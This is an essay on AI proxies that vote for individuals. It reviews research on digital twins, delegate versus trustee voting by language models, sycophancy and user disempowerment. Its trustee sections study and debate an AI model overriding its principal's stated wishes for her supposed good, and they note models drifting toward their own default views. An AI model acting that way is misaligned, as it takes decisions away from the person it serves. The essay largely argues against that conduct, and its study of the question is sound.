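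Even the clear part of her instruction leaves the proxy with a choice. Suppose the option with the most votes wins, and a poll of the assistant's users puts A at 20%, B at 38% and C at 42%. A vote for A might express her view best, but a vote for B would do more to stop companies from overruling her. We can't tell from her remark in January which she would want, and a proxy that chose B would be relying on its own judgment of how other people will vote.

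The proxy could resolve most of this by asking her whether she objects to warnings or only to refusals. If she does not answer before the vote closes, abstaining would fit her words worst, because it would help the one option they clearly exclude. If there is also no poll to go on, A is the safer reading. Nobody could say that an assistant that simply complies has overruled her, while a vote for B depends on the proxy's view that a warning is not interference.

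## Can a proxy vote as the person would have voted?

Ana's remark in January left her proxy to choose between option A, where the assistant complies, and option B, where it warns her first. A proxy that follows predicted wishes can also use the messages she has written since, and these suggest she would choose B. How much the proxy should rely on them depends on how well software can predict one person's choices and on what counts as a correct prediction.

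### Representational equivalence

A proxy could aim to say exactly what its principal would say, or only to bring about the same result. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, choose the second target. They divide a group decision into behaviour and a mechanism. Behaviour, π, is how likely each participant is to say or do each thing in a given situation. The mechanism, τ, turns those actions into an outcome, ω, and could be a voting rule or a mediator. Software with behaviour π̃ represents people whose real behaviour is π* if:

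E[Q(ω)] under π̃ and τ = E[Q(ω)] under π* and τ

Here Q scores an outcome by what it is worth to each participant, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The equation must hold for every mechanism and every scoring function under consideration. Jarrett and colleagues grade an imperfect representative by the largest gap between the two sides of the equation, so a smaller gap means a better representative.

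This requirement is weaker than copying people exactly, because much of what people say has no effect on the outcome. If Ana would write "B, obviously" and her proxy writes "I choose B", the count is the same. Jarrett and colleagues therefore consider word-for-word matching too strong a test. They also consider it too weak for judging imperfect copies, because a small early difference can grow as the discussion continues.

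On a single ballot, however, the equation can be too easy to satisfy. Ana is one of many thousands of voters, so a proxy that voted against her wishes would almost certainly leave the outcome unchanged. The test becomes demanding only if it includes cases where her vote is decisive, because the proxy then has to choose each option as often as she would. Errors can also cancel out. If Ana wants A and her neighbour wants B, but Ana's proxy votes for B and her neighbour's votes for A, the totals are right even though both people have been misrepresented. The definition suits a researcher who wants to know what a group would decide, but a proxy also has to vote as its own principal would.

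### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on records of 1,662 group discussions involving 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model combined these opinions into a draft statement meant to win the whole group's approval. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the model revised it.

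The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models to write a person's critique, given the question, that person's opinion and the draft. They tested the models on people and questions not in the training data. When critiques from the fine-tuned models replaced the real ones, the revised statements lost little or none of their estimated approval. Models without fine-tuning did significantly worse.

An outcome test can miss that a proxy has badly misrepresented someone. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique with a model's, the statement changed little, even with the weakest model, probably because the mediating model tended to disregard outliers.

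The models also had an easier task than Ana's proxy, because repeating a view someone has already stated is easier than predicting their view on something new. In an example about a wealth tax, a participant accepted the tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad, and the larger fine-tuned model made the same point. But the participant's critique includes the words "as I said earlier", so the warning was probably already in the opinion the model had read.

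Jarrett and colleagues used another model to estimate the participants' approval of the critiques, rather than asking the participants whether the critiques represented their views. They accept that human endorsement would be the strongest test. They built their representatives to simulate policies before adoption, and do not advocate replacing people with them.

### Augmented democracy in Brazil

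Hidalgo introduced the term "augmented democracy" in 2018 for using software agents to let citizens decide on individual policies rather than only choose between candidates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes an experiment first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

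The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half of the volunteers, then tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, and three others were right about 70% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. A harder baseline, the "bundle rule", assumes that people always pick the proposals of the candidate who shares their politics. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate's programme, a case where the rule makes no prediction.

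This is good evidence that people's views on policy do not simply follow party lines, and that a model can learn some of the pattern. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict an individual's choices. The models had seen no choices by the people in the test half and knew only facts such as their politics, age, sex, education and location, so two people with the same description would get the same predictions. Some models also changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, in some cases more than 30% of the time.

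### Digital twins

In this field, a digital twin is a language model given a long record of one person's answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

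Their best-known result is a normalised accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a later study of twins, Park and colleagues reported 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.74 for models given only demographic facts. The figure for economic games was 0.66.

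Averages like these hide large differences between questions. One of Park and colleagues' analyses shows raw accuracy of 75% on a question about prayer in public schools but only 33% on one about spending on space exploration. The spending question has three main answers, so guessing would do about as well.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset by Toubia and colleagues, covers about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Digital twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate on 17 held-out tasks, or 87.7% after normalising. The study compared the twins with random answers, which are a weak baseline because a model with no information about a person can still predict what most people would answer.

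Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their team included Toubia, so they had little reason to make the twins look bad. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and gave the twins the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

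| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which was not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at ranking people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic models might put both at 3, while full twins might put them at 3 and 5. The twins' order is right, but each rating is still one point too high. A proxy has to predict whether Ana dislikes interference enough to vote for A, not only whether she dislikes it more than her neighbour does.

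These results are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, who found that interviews gave a clear advantage over demographics. Interviews may reveal more than questionnaires. But Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. Well-known surveys may also appear in a model's training data, whereas many of the questions in the new studies were new. Until someone compares interview-based and questionnaire-based twins on the same new questions, the less favourable results are the safer guide to how well a proxy would predict a person's vote on an unfamiliar proposal.

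Ana's proxy has only her messages to work from, not an interview or a questionnaire. The closest test is of Facebook posts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models people's posts and asked the models to complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer samples of text did not reliably reduce the error. This result may not carry over to voting, since a message about trading could reveal more about Ana's view of option B than a holiday post reveals about someone's conscientiousness. Even so, having plenty of someone's writing does not guarantee a prediction specific to that person.

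Peng and colleagues also tried stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but found only modest performance with every model. They then trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of what decides people's answers was missing from the record, so a better model could not recover it.

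### Whose votes are harder to predict

In Brazil, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without one. The researchers balanced the training groups to make sure that the political gap wasn't simply due to liberals outnumbering conservatives. Peng and colleagues also found their American twins more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Unlike the Brazilian models, the twins were also more accurate for political moderates, so the political pattern may depend on the country or the questions. Di Cursi and colleagues found that their models did best near the middle of each personality scale and often predicted scores close to the middle for people whose own scores were not.

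These gaps would give some voters more influence than others. In a yes/no vote, each wrong vote cancels a right one, so a proxy that is right with probability p adds, on average, this many votes to its principal's side:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose proxies are right 75% of the time for graduates and 65% for everyone else. The average graduate's proxy then adds 0.5 of a vote and the average non-graduate's adds 0.3. Every ballot counts equally, but the graduates have two-thirds more influence per person. (The figures are invented, but they lie on either side of the 68% that medical surrogates achieve.)

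By the same formula, a proxy that is right about someone only 30% of the time adds −0.4 of a vote, so that person would be better off without one. An average accuracy of 70% can easily include such people, and they are most likely to be those whose views are unusual for someone of their description.

Ana could check her proxy by answering some old ballot questions herself and comparing her answers with the proxy's. She would need a fair number of questions, because even if the answers matched on 30 out of 40, the proxy's true rate of agreement with her on questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

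### Snap answers, considered answers and deliberation

"What Ana would say" could mean her first reaction, her answer after an evening spent considering the three options, or her answer after arguing about them with other users. She might pick A at first, settle on B after some thought, and change to C after hearing from people who had lost their savings. The discussion might also lead her back to A.

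Most tests of individual twins use survey answers, which are probably closer to first reactions. Even these answers change, since the two accuracy figures for *Twin-2K-500* imply that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. A set of probabilities therefore describes what Ana would say better than a single answer does, and this creates a conflict between serving individuals and reproducing the group's result.

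Suppose each of 1,000 users would choose B with probability 60%, A with 25% and C with 15%. Proxies that always pick the likeliest answer would match their users 60% of the time but would cast all 1,000 votes for B. Proxies that choose at random in those proportions would give B 600 votes, A 250 and C 150 on average, as Jarrett and colleagues' definition requires, but would match their users only 44.5% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). A user who wants her proxy to vote as she would have should prefer the first policy, although it leaves minority views out of the count.

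Researchers could test predictions of considered answers by giving people the material and enough time, then recording what they decide. Without such a test, people may treat a twin's mistakes as improvements. Peng and colleagues found that their twins answered correctly on facts that the real people got wrong, and reasoned more like textbook decision-makers. A twin that combines Ana's profile with the model's knowledge may still not give the answer she would reach if she were better informed, because nothing shows that she would draw the same conclusion from the same facts. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

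A prediction of what Ana would answer after deliberation cannot be checked in the same way, because it is needed only if she doesn't take part, and then there is no answer to compare it with. What she would have concluded also depends on who else was there and what they said. Researchers could assign similar people to discussions at random and measure how their views change on average, but that would not show how Ana's would have changed. Even in the consensus experiment, the models predicted only reactions to a draft, because participants never saw each other's opinions.

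In Gudiño-Rosero's later work, software agents deliberate with each other. Each agent draws on one Swiss lawmaker's record from 2003 to 2023, and agents from the same party work out a joint statement on a proposal. For twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, these statements often covered a wider range of the party's views than its official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. This makes them useful for showing disagreements that the official line leaves out. But even a statement that covers every view in a party may not be one its lawmakers would have agreed on after a real debate.

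AI Frontiers raises the deeper problem that there may be no finished preference for software to discover beforehand, because on a view of democracy that it traces to Aristotle, people create their political preferences through education, discussion and debate. This is most plausible for new questions, such as whether software should warn Ana. But a proxy that follows predicted wishes has to predict only what she would choose if she were given the ballot today.

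### People who would otherwise abstain

The case for prediction is strongest when the person would otherwise not vote. AI Frontiers notes that turnout is often lower among poorer people, and argues that equal access to proxies could give everyone a more equal say. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that every citizen have an AI delegate that votes on all legislation. The citizen would decide how much freedom the delegate has and when to step in. Lavi sets aside errors and bias as problems that engineers must solve first, but a proxy may not need to be very accurate to be better than not voting. By the formula above, a proxy that is right 70% of the time adds an average of 0.4 of a vote to its principal's side, while abstaining adds nothing.

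In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested whether such proxies could counteract the effects of low turnout. They used data from three American national elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget. They gave the language models facts about each voter, including their political interests and, in Aarau, the kinds of project they favoured.

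On average, the models' choices matched the voters' 84.5% of the time in the American elections, which had two options. In Aarau the match was only 5.7%. Pournaras (2025) explains in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that voters there had 33 projects to choose from and ten points to distribute among at least three of them. A conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models.

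Yet the collective results were much closer. When Majumdar and colleagues counted the Aarau votes with proportional methods, the winners overlapped by about 70% with those chosen by the human votes. One of these methods, equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters' shares can pay for it. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. Even when 80% of the voters dropped out and nobody replaced them, 84% of the winners stayed the same. The good collective result is therefore due in large part to the voting method, and is little evidence that any one person's proxy voted correctly.

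To study abstention, the researchers removed the ballots of people whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, and had the models vote in their place. Replacing 94 of the 126 low-engagement voters restored the original result better than replacing randomly chosen voters, by up to 50% under the equal shares voting rule. This is the best evidence that proxies could help where turnout is low, because it suggests that the missing voters wanted something different from the rest and that the models captured some of that difference.

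But all of these "abstainers" had voted, so the researchers had ballots to compare with. According to Pournaras, 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters took part. The other 12,600 or so may have quite different views, and most of them have probably never told the city what kinds of project they like. When the researchers withheld that information from the models, the match with voters' choices fell by 18.1%. So a proxy may have the least information about the people who most need one.

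Majumdar and colleagues do not recommend replacing voters with AI. They would limit it to people who intend to take part but face some barrier, since others abstain deliberately. They also want such representation to aim at making itself unnecessary by bringing people back to voting. An opt-in rule would help to separate the two groups, because someone who boycotts a vote is unlikely to appoint a proxy for it. (Whether even a correct prediction amounts to a vote is a separate question.)

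### Stereotypes, old views and privacy

One objection to predicting a person's vote is that it replaces the person with a stereotype. Peng and colleagues' results with digital twins support this objection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of models given only demographic facts, but by 0.252 from those of the real people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

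Group patterns can still help estimate what a population wants. In Brazil, the views of a random 5% of the volunteers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. This result is a good reason to use such models in opinion polls but a much weaker reason to let them cast votes, because a proxy that relies on group patterns would vote with the group even on behalf of someone who disagrees with it.

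Predictions can also go out of date. A person who votes regularly leaves a record of how her views change, but a proxy that votes for her stops that record from growing. If it also treats its own past votes as evidence, it will become more confident in a view that she may have dropped. AI Frontiers warns that people might come to believe the AI's version of their preferences, which would make the error harder to find. Designers can limit the damage by counting only her own words and choices as evidence, giving less weight to old ones, and asking her a few questions every month. The questions help only if she answers them, so they are least useful for people who appoint a proxy because they have stopped paying attention to politics.

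Privacy is another problem, since a file that predicts Ana's votes would be valuable to anyone who wanted to influence her. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect their data, that many people now share their politics openly, and that citizens will have less need for anonymity once power is widely distributed. These replies are not very convincing. Ordinary people don't have a bank's security staff. A secret ballot also protects voters from their employers and relatives, who could still pressure them even if power were widely distributed.

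A better reply is that proxies may not need so much data. When Peng and colleagues replaced each person's record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, the twins performed about as well. If that holds for voting, Ana could give her proxy a page or two of notes that she has read and corrected, rather than years of messages.

### Ana's predicted vote

Ana's proxy predicts that she would choose B, but a poor predictor would probably choose B too, because it is the compromise between complying and refusing, and models' predictions of people tend towards the middle. Peng and colleagues' twins also viewed technology more favourably than the real people did. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A proxy with the same bias could underestimate how much Ana minds a company interfering with her orders. If it also assumes that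 she reasons like a careful investor, it will predict that she wants protection after her losses. All of these errors would move the prediction away from A, the option closest to the one thing she has said.

The proxy can test for this by making the prediction again without her messages, first with only her demographic facts and then with nothing about her. If it still predicts B both times, her messages may have contributed nothing, and it has no good reason to set aside what she said in January. If it predicts B only with the messages, it should find the ones that made the difference. Suppose that in May she wrote to a friend, "I wish the app had warned me before I bought that." That sentence is specific, recent and in her own words, so it is much better evidence for B than a general impression of her personality. It would still be quicker to show her the sentence and ask whether it settles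 her vote.

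## Should a proxy ever vote for a person's interests against their wishes?

Nothing Ana has said or written suggests that she wants option C, under which the assistant would refuse the trades that have been losing her money. Her proxy could vote for C only as a trustee, on the grounds that refusals would be good for her. That depends first on whether software can judge what is good for a person. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, ran the most direct experiment so far by having the same language models vote both as delegates and as trustees. (Fulay was also the first author of the proposal for AI shareholder representatives.)

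### The delegate and trustee experiment

The researchers had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 invented Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on 15 policies on behalf of each person: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and smaller Claude Haiku. Ten of the policies, such as raising the minimum wage, were contested. The other five were on topics where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each policy came in two opposing versions, so a "yes" to one meant a "no" to the other.

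The researchers found each model's default by asking it, without giving it a profile, whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed, then voted for the outcome with the higher total.

The researchers calculated these totals in two ways. In the first, the model gave one score *u* for each of six five-year periods, and a number α between 0 and 1 reduced the weight of the later ones:

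U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In the second, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score:

U(α) = α × u_short + (1 − α) × u_long

A high α gives more weight to the future in the first formula but more weight to the short term in the second. At α = 0.9, the first formula gives the last five years 59% as much weight as the first five, while the second gives the long term only 10% of the total weight. One of the paper's charts labels its long-term trustee "α = 1", which makes sense only for the first formula, because α = 1 in the second would ignore the long term completely.

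Suppose Ana's ballot asked only whether to adopt option C. A trustee might give "yes" 40 in the short term, because refusals would annoy her, and 70 in the long term, because she would keep more of her money. It might give "no" 60 and 50. The second formula then gives:

yes: 40α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 30α

no: 60α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 10α

The two are equal, at 55, when α = 0.5. The proxy votes for C if α is lower and against it if α is higher. This threshold also depends on the scores, and would fall to 1/3 if the model had put the long-term value of "yes" at 60 instead of 70. The method doesn't determine the right α for Ana, and a model's guess about her welfare in ten years could easily be wrong by ten points.

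### Drift towards the model default

On the contested policies, trustees that gave more weight to the long term matched the model's default vote more often than delegates did. The rows for parties and incomes show averages across the four models.

| Votes matching the model default on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
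| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models' defaults leaned liberal. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees. The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so a trustee's vote depended much less on the person it represented. Conservatives may be badly served by delegates too, since Gudiño-Rosero found that models in Brazil predicted conservatives' choices less accurately than liberals'.

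Some of this drift comes from a tendency to vote yes. GPT-4o mini's long-term trustee voted to allow GM food on behalf of all 100 profiles, but when the statement was reversed, it voted to ban it on behalf of 97% of them. Claude Haiku's trustee voted to allow it on behalf of all the profiles and to ban it on behalf of 86%. Most defaults on the original statements were "yes", so a model that voted yes on everything would seem to drift towards its default.

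Averaging the paper's figures separately for the two versions helps to distinguish these effects. GPT-4o mini's agreement with its default rose from 63% to 94% on the original contested statements but fell from about 60% to 51% on the reversed ones, so most of its apparent drift is yes-voting. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose on both, from 58% to 74% and from 57% to 70%, which suggests a real shift towards its default. GPT-4o's also rose on both. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini isn't capable enough to give reliable scores.

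Even a real shift may not be a bias. The default was measured with a question about society and the trustee's view with one about a single person, but a policy can be good for both. One profile, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health who helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored "yes" at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and "no" at 50 in the short term and 40 in the long term. It may well be right that the pension would make her better off.

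Margaret's case also shows that the experiment compares more than short-term and long-term interests. "Yes" wins for her at every value of α. The trustee disagrees with the delegate because the scores measure her personal benefit, while she would be voting on principle. Someone who votes against a pension they would gain from may understand their own interests well. In Rehfeld's terms, the trustee has changed both whose good the vote is for and whose judgment decides it.

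Models also drift when they are only trying to predict the answers of the real people they represent. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for universal improvements in healthcare, and more supportive of government regulation of fees. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to reason towards answers that fit a person's political profile. This improved their predictions on American, European and Swiss data but did not fully remove the bias. A delegate that relies on predictions therefore has some of the same problem as a trustee, although developers can test the delegate's predictions against people's real answers and have no such answers for a trustee.

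A default can also change during a conversation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models' positions on political topics shifted with the user's terminology, assumptions and stated ideology. If Ana's trustee is shown her January remark, it may score option A higher as a result. The proxy could then repeat her opinion while presenting it as an independent judgment about her welfare.

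### Expert evidence or the model default?

On the five issues where experts agree, most trustees' votes moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income ones. GPT-4o mini was the exception. Its votes moved away from the experts' position on average, again because it voted contradictorily on GM food and tariffs.

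The experiment cannot show whether trustees follow the evidence when there is some or vote their defaults regardless. In 39 of the 40 combinations of model and consensus statement, the model's default already matched the expert view, so a trustee that always voted its default would have produced almost the same results as one that weighed the evidence.

The remaining case doesn't settle the question. Claude Sonnet's default was "no" both to allowing GM food on the grounds that it is safe and to banning it. Its trustee apparently sided with the experts on both statements, but those defaults hardly form a coherent position to drift towards.

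A better test would use a model whose default view the experts reject. For example, researchers could fine-tune a model to favour high tariffs and see whether its trustee votes followed the experts or the new default. They could also give a trustee good evidence against its default view and measure how far its scores moved.

Even a perfect match with expert opinion would not prove that a trustee had served anyone's interests. Experts can establish that fluoride prevents tooth decay, but a voter may still object to the government putting it in everyone's water. Fulay and colleagues treat expert consensus only as a stand-in for a good decision. They also point out that their voters are invented, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees helped them. If the delegates exaggerated how uniformly Republicans vote, the rise from 19% to 62% is exaggerated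 too.

The models tested are now old. Fulay and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models or real voters. The original experiment cost about $500, so repeating it with newer models would not be expensive. It isn't clear what the results would be. The two larger models showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee than the smaller ones did, but yes-voting by the smaller models makes that comparison unreliable.

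### Arguments for trusteeship

One argument for the trustee model is that the proxy may know more than the person. It could read all of a long technical proposal that she would never open. But the proxy can usually share what it knows and leave the decision to her, and the same reply applies to Burke's claim to better judgment. Defenders of trusteeship can reply that she won't read what the proxy shares either, so it should vote as she would if she were fully informed. Fulay and colleagues connect this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "extrapolated volition", or what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

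To do this, a proxy would have to predict how new information would change her mind, and current models are bad at such predictions. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested them on data from America in One Room, an event where American voters discussed policy using balanced briefing materials. None of the models matched how people revised their beliefs. The real participants became less hostile to the opposing party, but GPT-5.1's simulations of them became more hostile. The paper attributes such failures to the model relying more on a stereotype of the person than on the information it had just received.

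*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired human participants with simulated versions of themselves and tested 18 models. Newer and more capable models did not always do better. The models' accuracy depended heavily on starting from the person's real beliefs, and the simulated beliefs drifted away from these over several rounds. A simulated "fully informed Ana" might therefore bear little resemblance to Ana, even if the proxy told the simulation only true things.

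Weakness of will gives trustees a better argument, because the proxy can appeal to the person's own considered judgment. Ana may decide on Sunday that she trades too much and then trade again on Monday. A proxy that carries out every order acts on her Monday impulse and ignores her Sunday judgment. But this argument applies more to her trades than to her vote, because she can vote at a calm moment when she isn't watching a share price fall. If she rejects C then, her trading habits don't show that her vote is weak-willed. She may be willing to lose some money in order to decide for herself.

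A third argument starts from people's preference for systems that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, although flattery worsened their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system and then chose one to continue with. The flattering system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

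In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe signs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe signs more often than usual. Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them.

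These findings are good evidence against using people's immediate approval to train or judge a proxy, but much weaker evidence for overriding a vote, because a proxy can obey someone without flattering them. An honest delegate would tell Ana that her trades have lost money for five months, rather than flatter her by calling them shrewd, and then vote as she asked.

### The objection from paternalism

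Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. People who object to it usually accept that others sometimes know better, but they think an adult should be free to decide what to risk and what to give up, even when the decision turns out badly.

Sharma and colleagues make a version of this objection, even though their own findings show that pleasing users can harm them. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, and argue that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for a user's risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. Their definition of disempowerment includes actions that someone else takes on the person's behalf. In their example, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, they have lost some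 power, even though they still understand the issue and know what they think. A proxy that voted for C against Ana's wishes would disempower her in the same way.

Someone also has to decide what counts as good for her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper in favour of designing AI to help people flourish, asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, but doesn't answer the question. Unless the principal defined it herself, the companies behind a trustee proxy's software would in practice define it for her.

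Mistakes would be hard to detect. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that developers should train models on long-term outcomes instead of engagement, but accepts that follow-up data can be sparse and biased, and that collecting it could invade users' privacy. Votes are even harder to evaluate, because Ana lives under only one of the three options. If C wins and her savings grow, nobody can be sure what she would have done if she had been warned.

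In a large vote, overriding Ana's wishes also does her very little good. Suppose option C would save her $3,000, and her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result. Voting for C then gives her an expected benefit of 30 cents, but her proxy would certainly have voted against her wishes.

A defender of trustees could correctly reply that thousands of proxies voting for C together might well decide the result. But if they all run on the same model, this is also when a mistaken default does the most damage. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread trusteeship could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

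There is little evidence about what people want from their own proxies. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to design agents that represented their preferences about household energy. At first, all of them preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence once it had earned their trust. The sample is small, and people may feel differently about voting. Still, few people have strong convictions about energy tariffs, so it is telling that every participant initially wanted to approve the agent's actions.

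### Advise but obey

Several arrangements give a person some of a trustee's benefits without letting the proxy overrule her at will. In the simplest, the proxy argues its case before the vote and then votes as she instructs. Doctors, whom Erickson uses as an example of fiduciaries, already work roughly like this. A doctor who thinks an operation is necessary still needs the patient's consent if the patient is able to give it.

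*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* recommends that a model keep its objections brief, refer to the user's own goals, and let the user override the objections. For Ana, an objection might read: "You told me you were saving for a deposit. Option C would have blocked trades that cost you $3,000 this year." She can check both of these claims, unlike a general warning about the dangers of trading, which would probably sound the same for every user.

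This arrangement takes some of Ana's attention, and it doesn't help when she can't be reached. It also works only if the proxy accepts her answer. If the proxy raises the same objection every evening until she gives in, it is no longer really obeying her.

An obedient proxy may still refuse to take part in something terrible. Suppose Ana's messages suggest that she is in a psychiatric crisis, and she tells her proxy to vote for a rule that would let her empty her retirement account overnight. The proxy could abstain and urge her to talk to someone she trusts. But a good reason to withhold her vote is not enough to justify casting it for the other side. That would use the power she gave the proxy to defeat her, when abstaining would have left the decision to the other voters.

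### A trustee only on means

Ana could also set the goal and leave the proxy to judge how to reach it. One of Fell's participants said she could not understand energy tariffs and would be happy to let AI find the best one. She knew what she wanted and lacked only the time or knowledge to get it. Many votes are similar, such as a choice between two data formats when the principal cares only about being able to move her files.

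The proxy would then judge what Burke called matters of reason and leave matters of will to its principal. Fulay and colleagues' trustees combined the two in a single score. A proxy that reported its factual forecasts separately would be easier to correct, because Ana could reject its view of her values and still use its estimate of her losses.

Almost anything can count as a means if the goal is broad enough. If Ana's goal is to stop companies from overruling her, her proxy can choose between A and B but cannot vote for C. If her goal is financial security, C may be the best means to it. If her goal is "a good life", the proxy would be a full trustee. So she has to state the goal at the level she cares about, and the proxy must not replace it with a more general one. When two of her goals conflict, as financial security and not being overruled do here, she should choose between them.

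### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes want protection from their own later choices. They ask a friend to hold their car keys at a party, or put savings in an account that charges for early withdrawals. A principal can do the same by telling her proxy in advance to ignore certain instructions. This is the best case for voting against someone's wishes, because she authorized the vote herself and the proxy isn't relying on anyone's theory of her welfare.

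Economists have studied the problem for decades. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites several of their papers, including a 2006 analysis by Amador, Werning and Angeletos of the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. People who expect temptation benefit from limiting their future choices. But they also expect to learn more, and a strict commitment would stop them from using what they learn.

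A proxy therefore has to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind, though Ana might send the same message in either case: "Ignore what I said in January." Delaying her cancellation by three days can help, because an impulse will often have passed by then, while a considered change of mind will usually last. She would lose some flexibility, since a vote might close during the delay. She should also limit the commitment to a named subject and give it an end date, because the longer it lasts, the more she may learn that she didn't know when she made it.

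Choosing α would let Ana bind her proxy only on how much to favour the future, because the model would still supply the scores. Whatever α Margaret chose between 0 and 1, the trustee would vote for the pension. To protect a conviction, she would have to state it as a limit that no score can outweigh, such as "never vote to expand government pensions".

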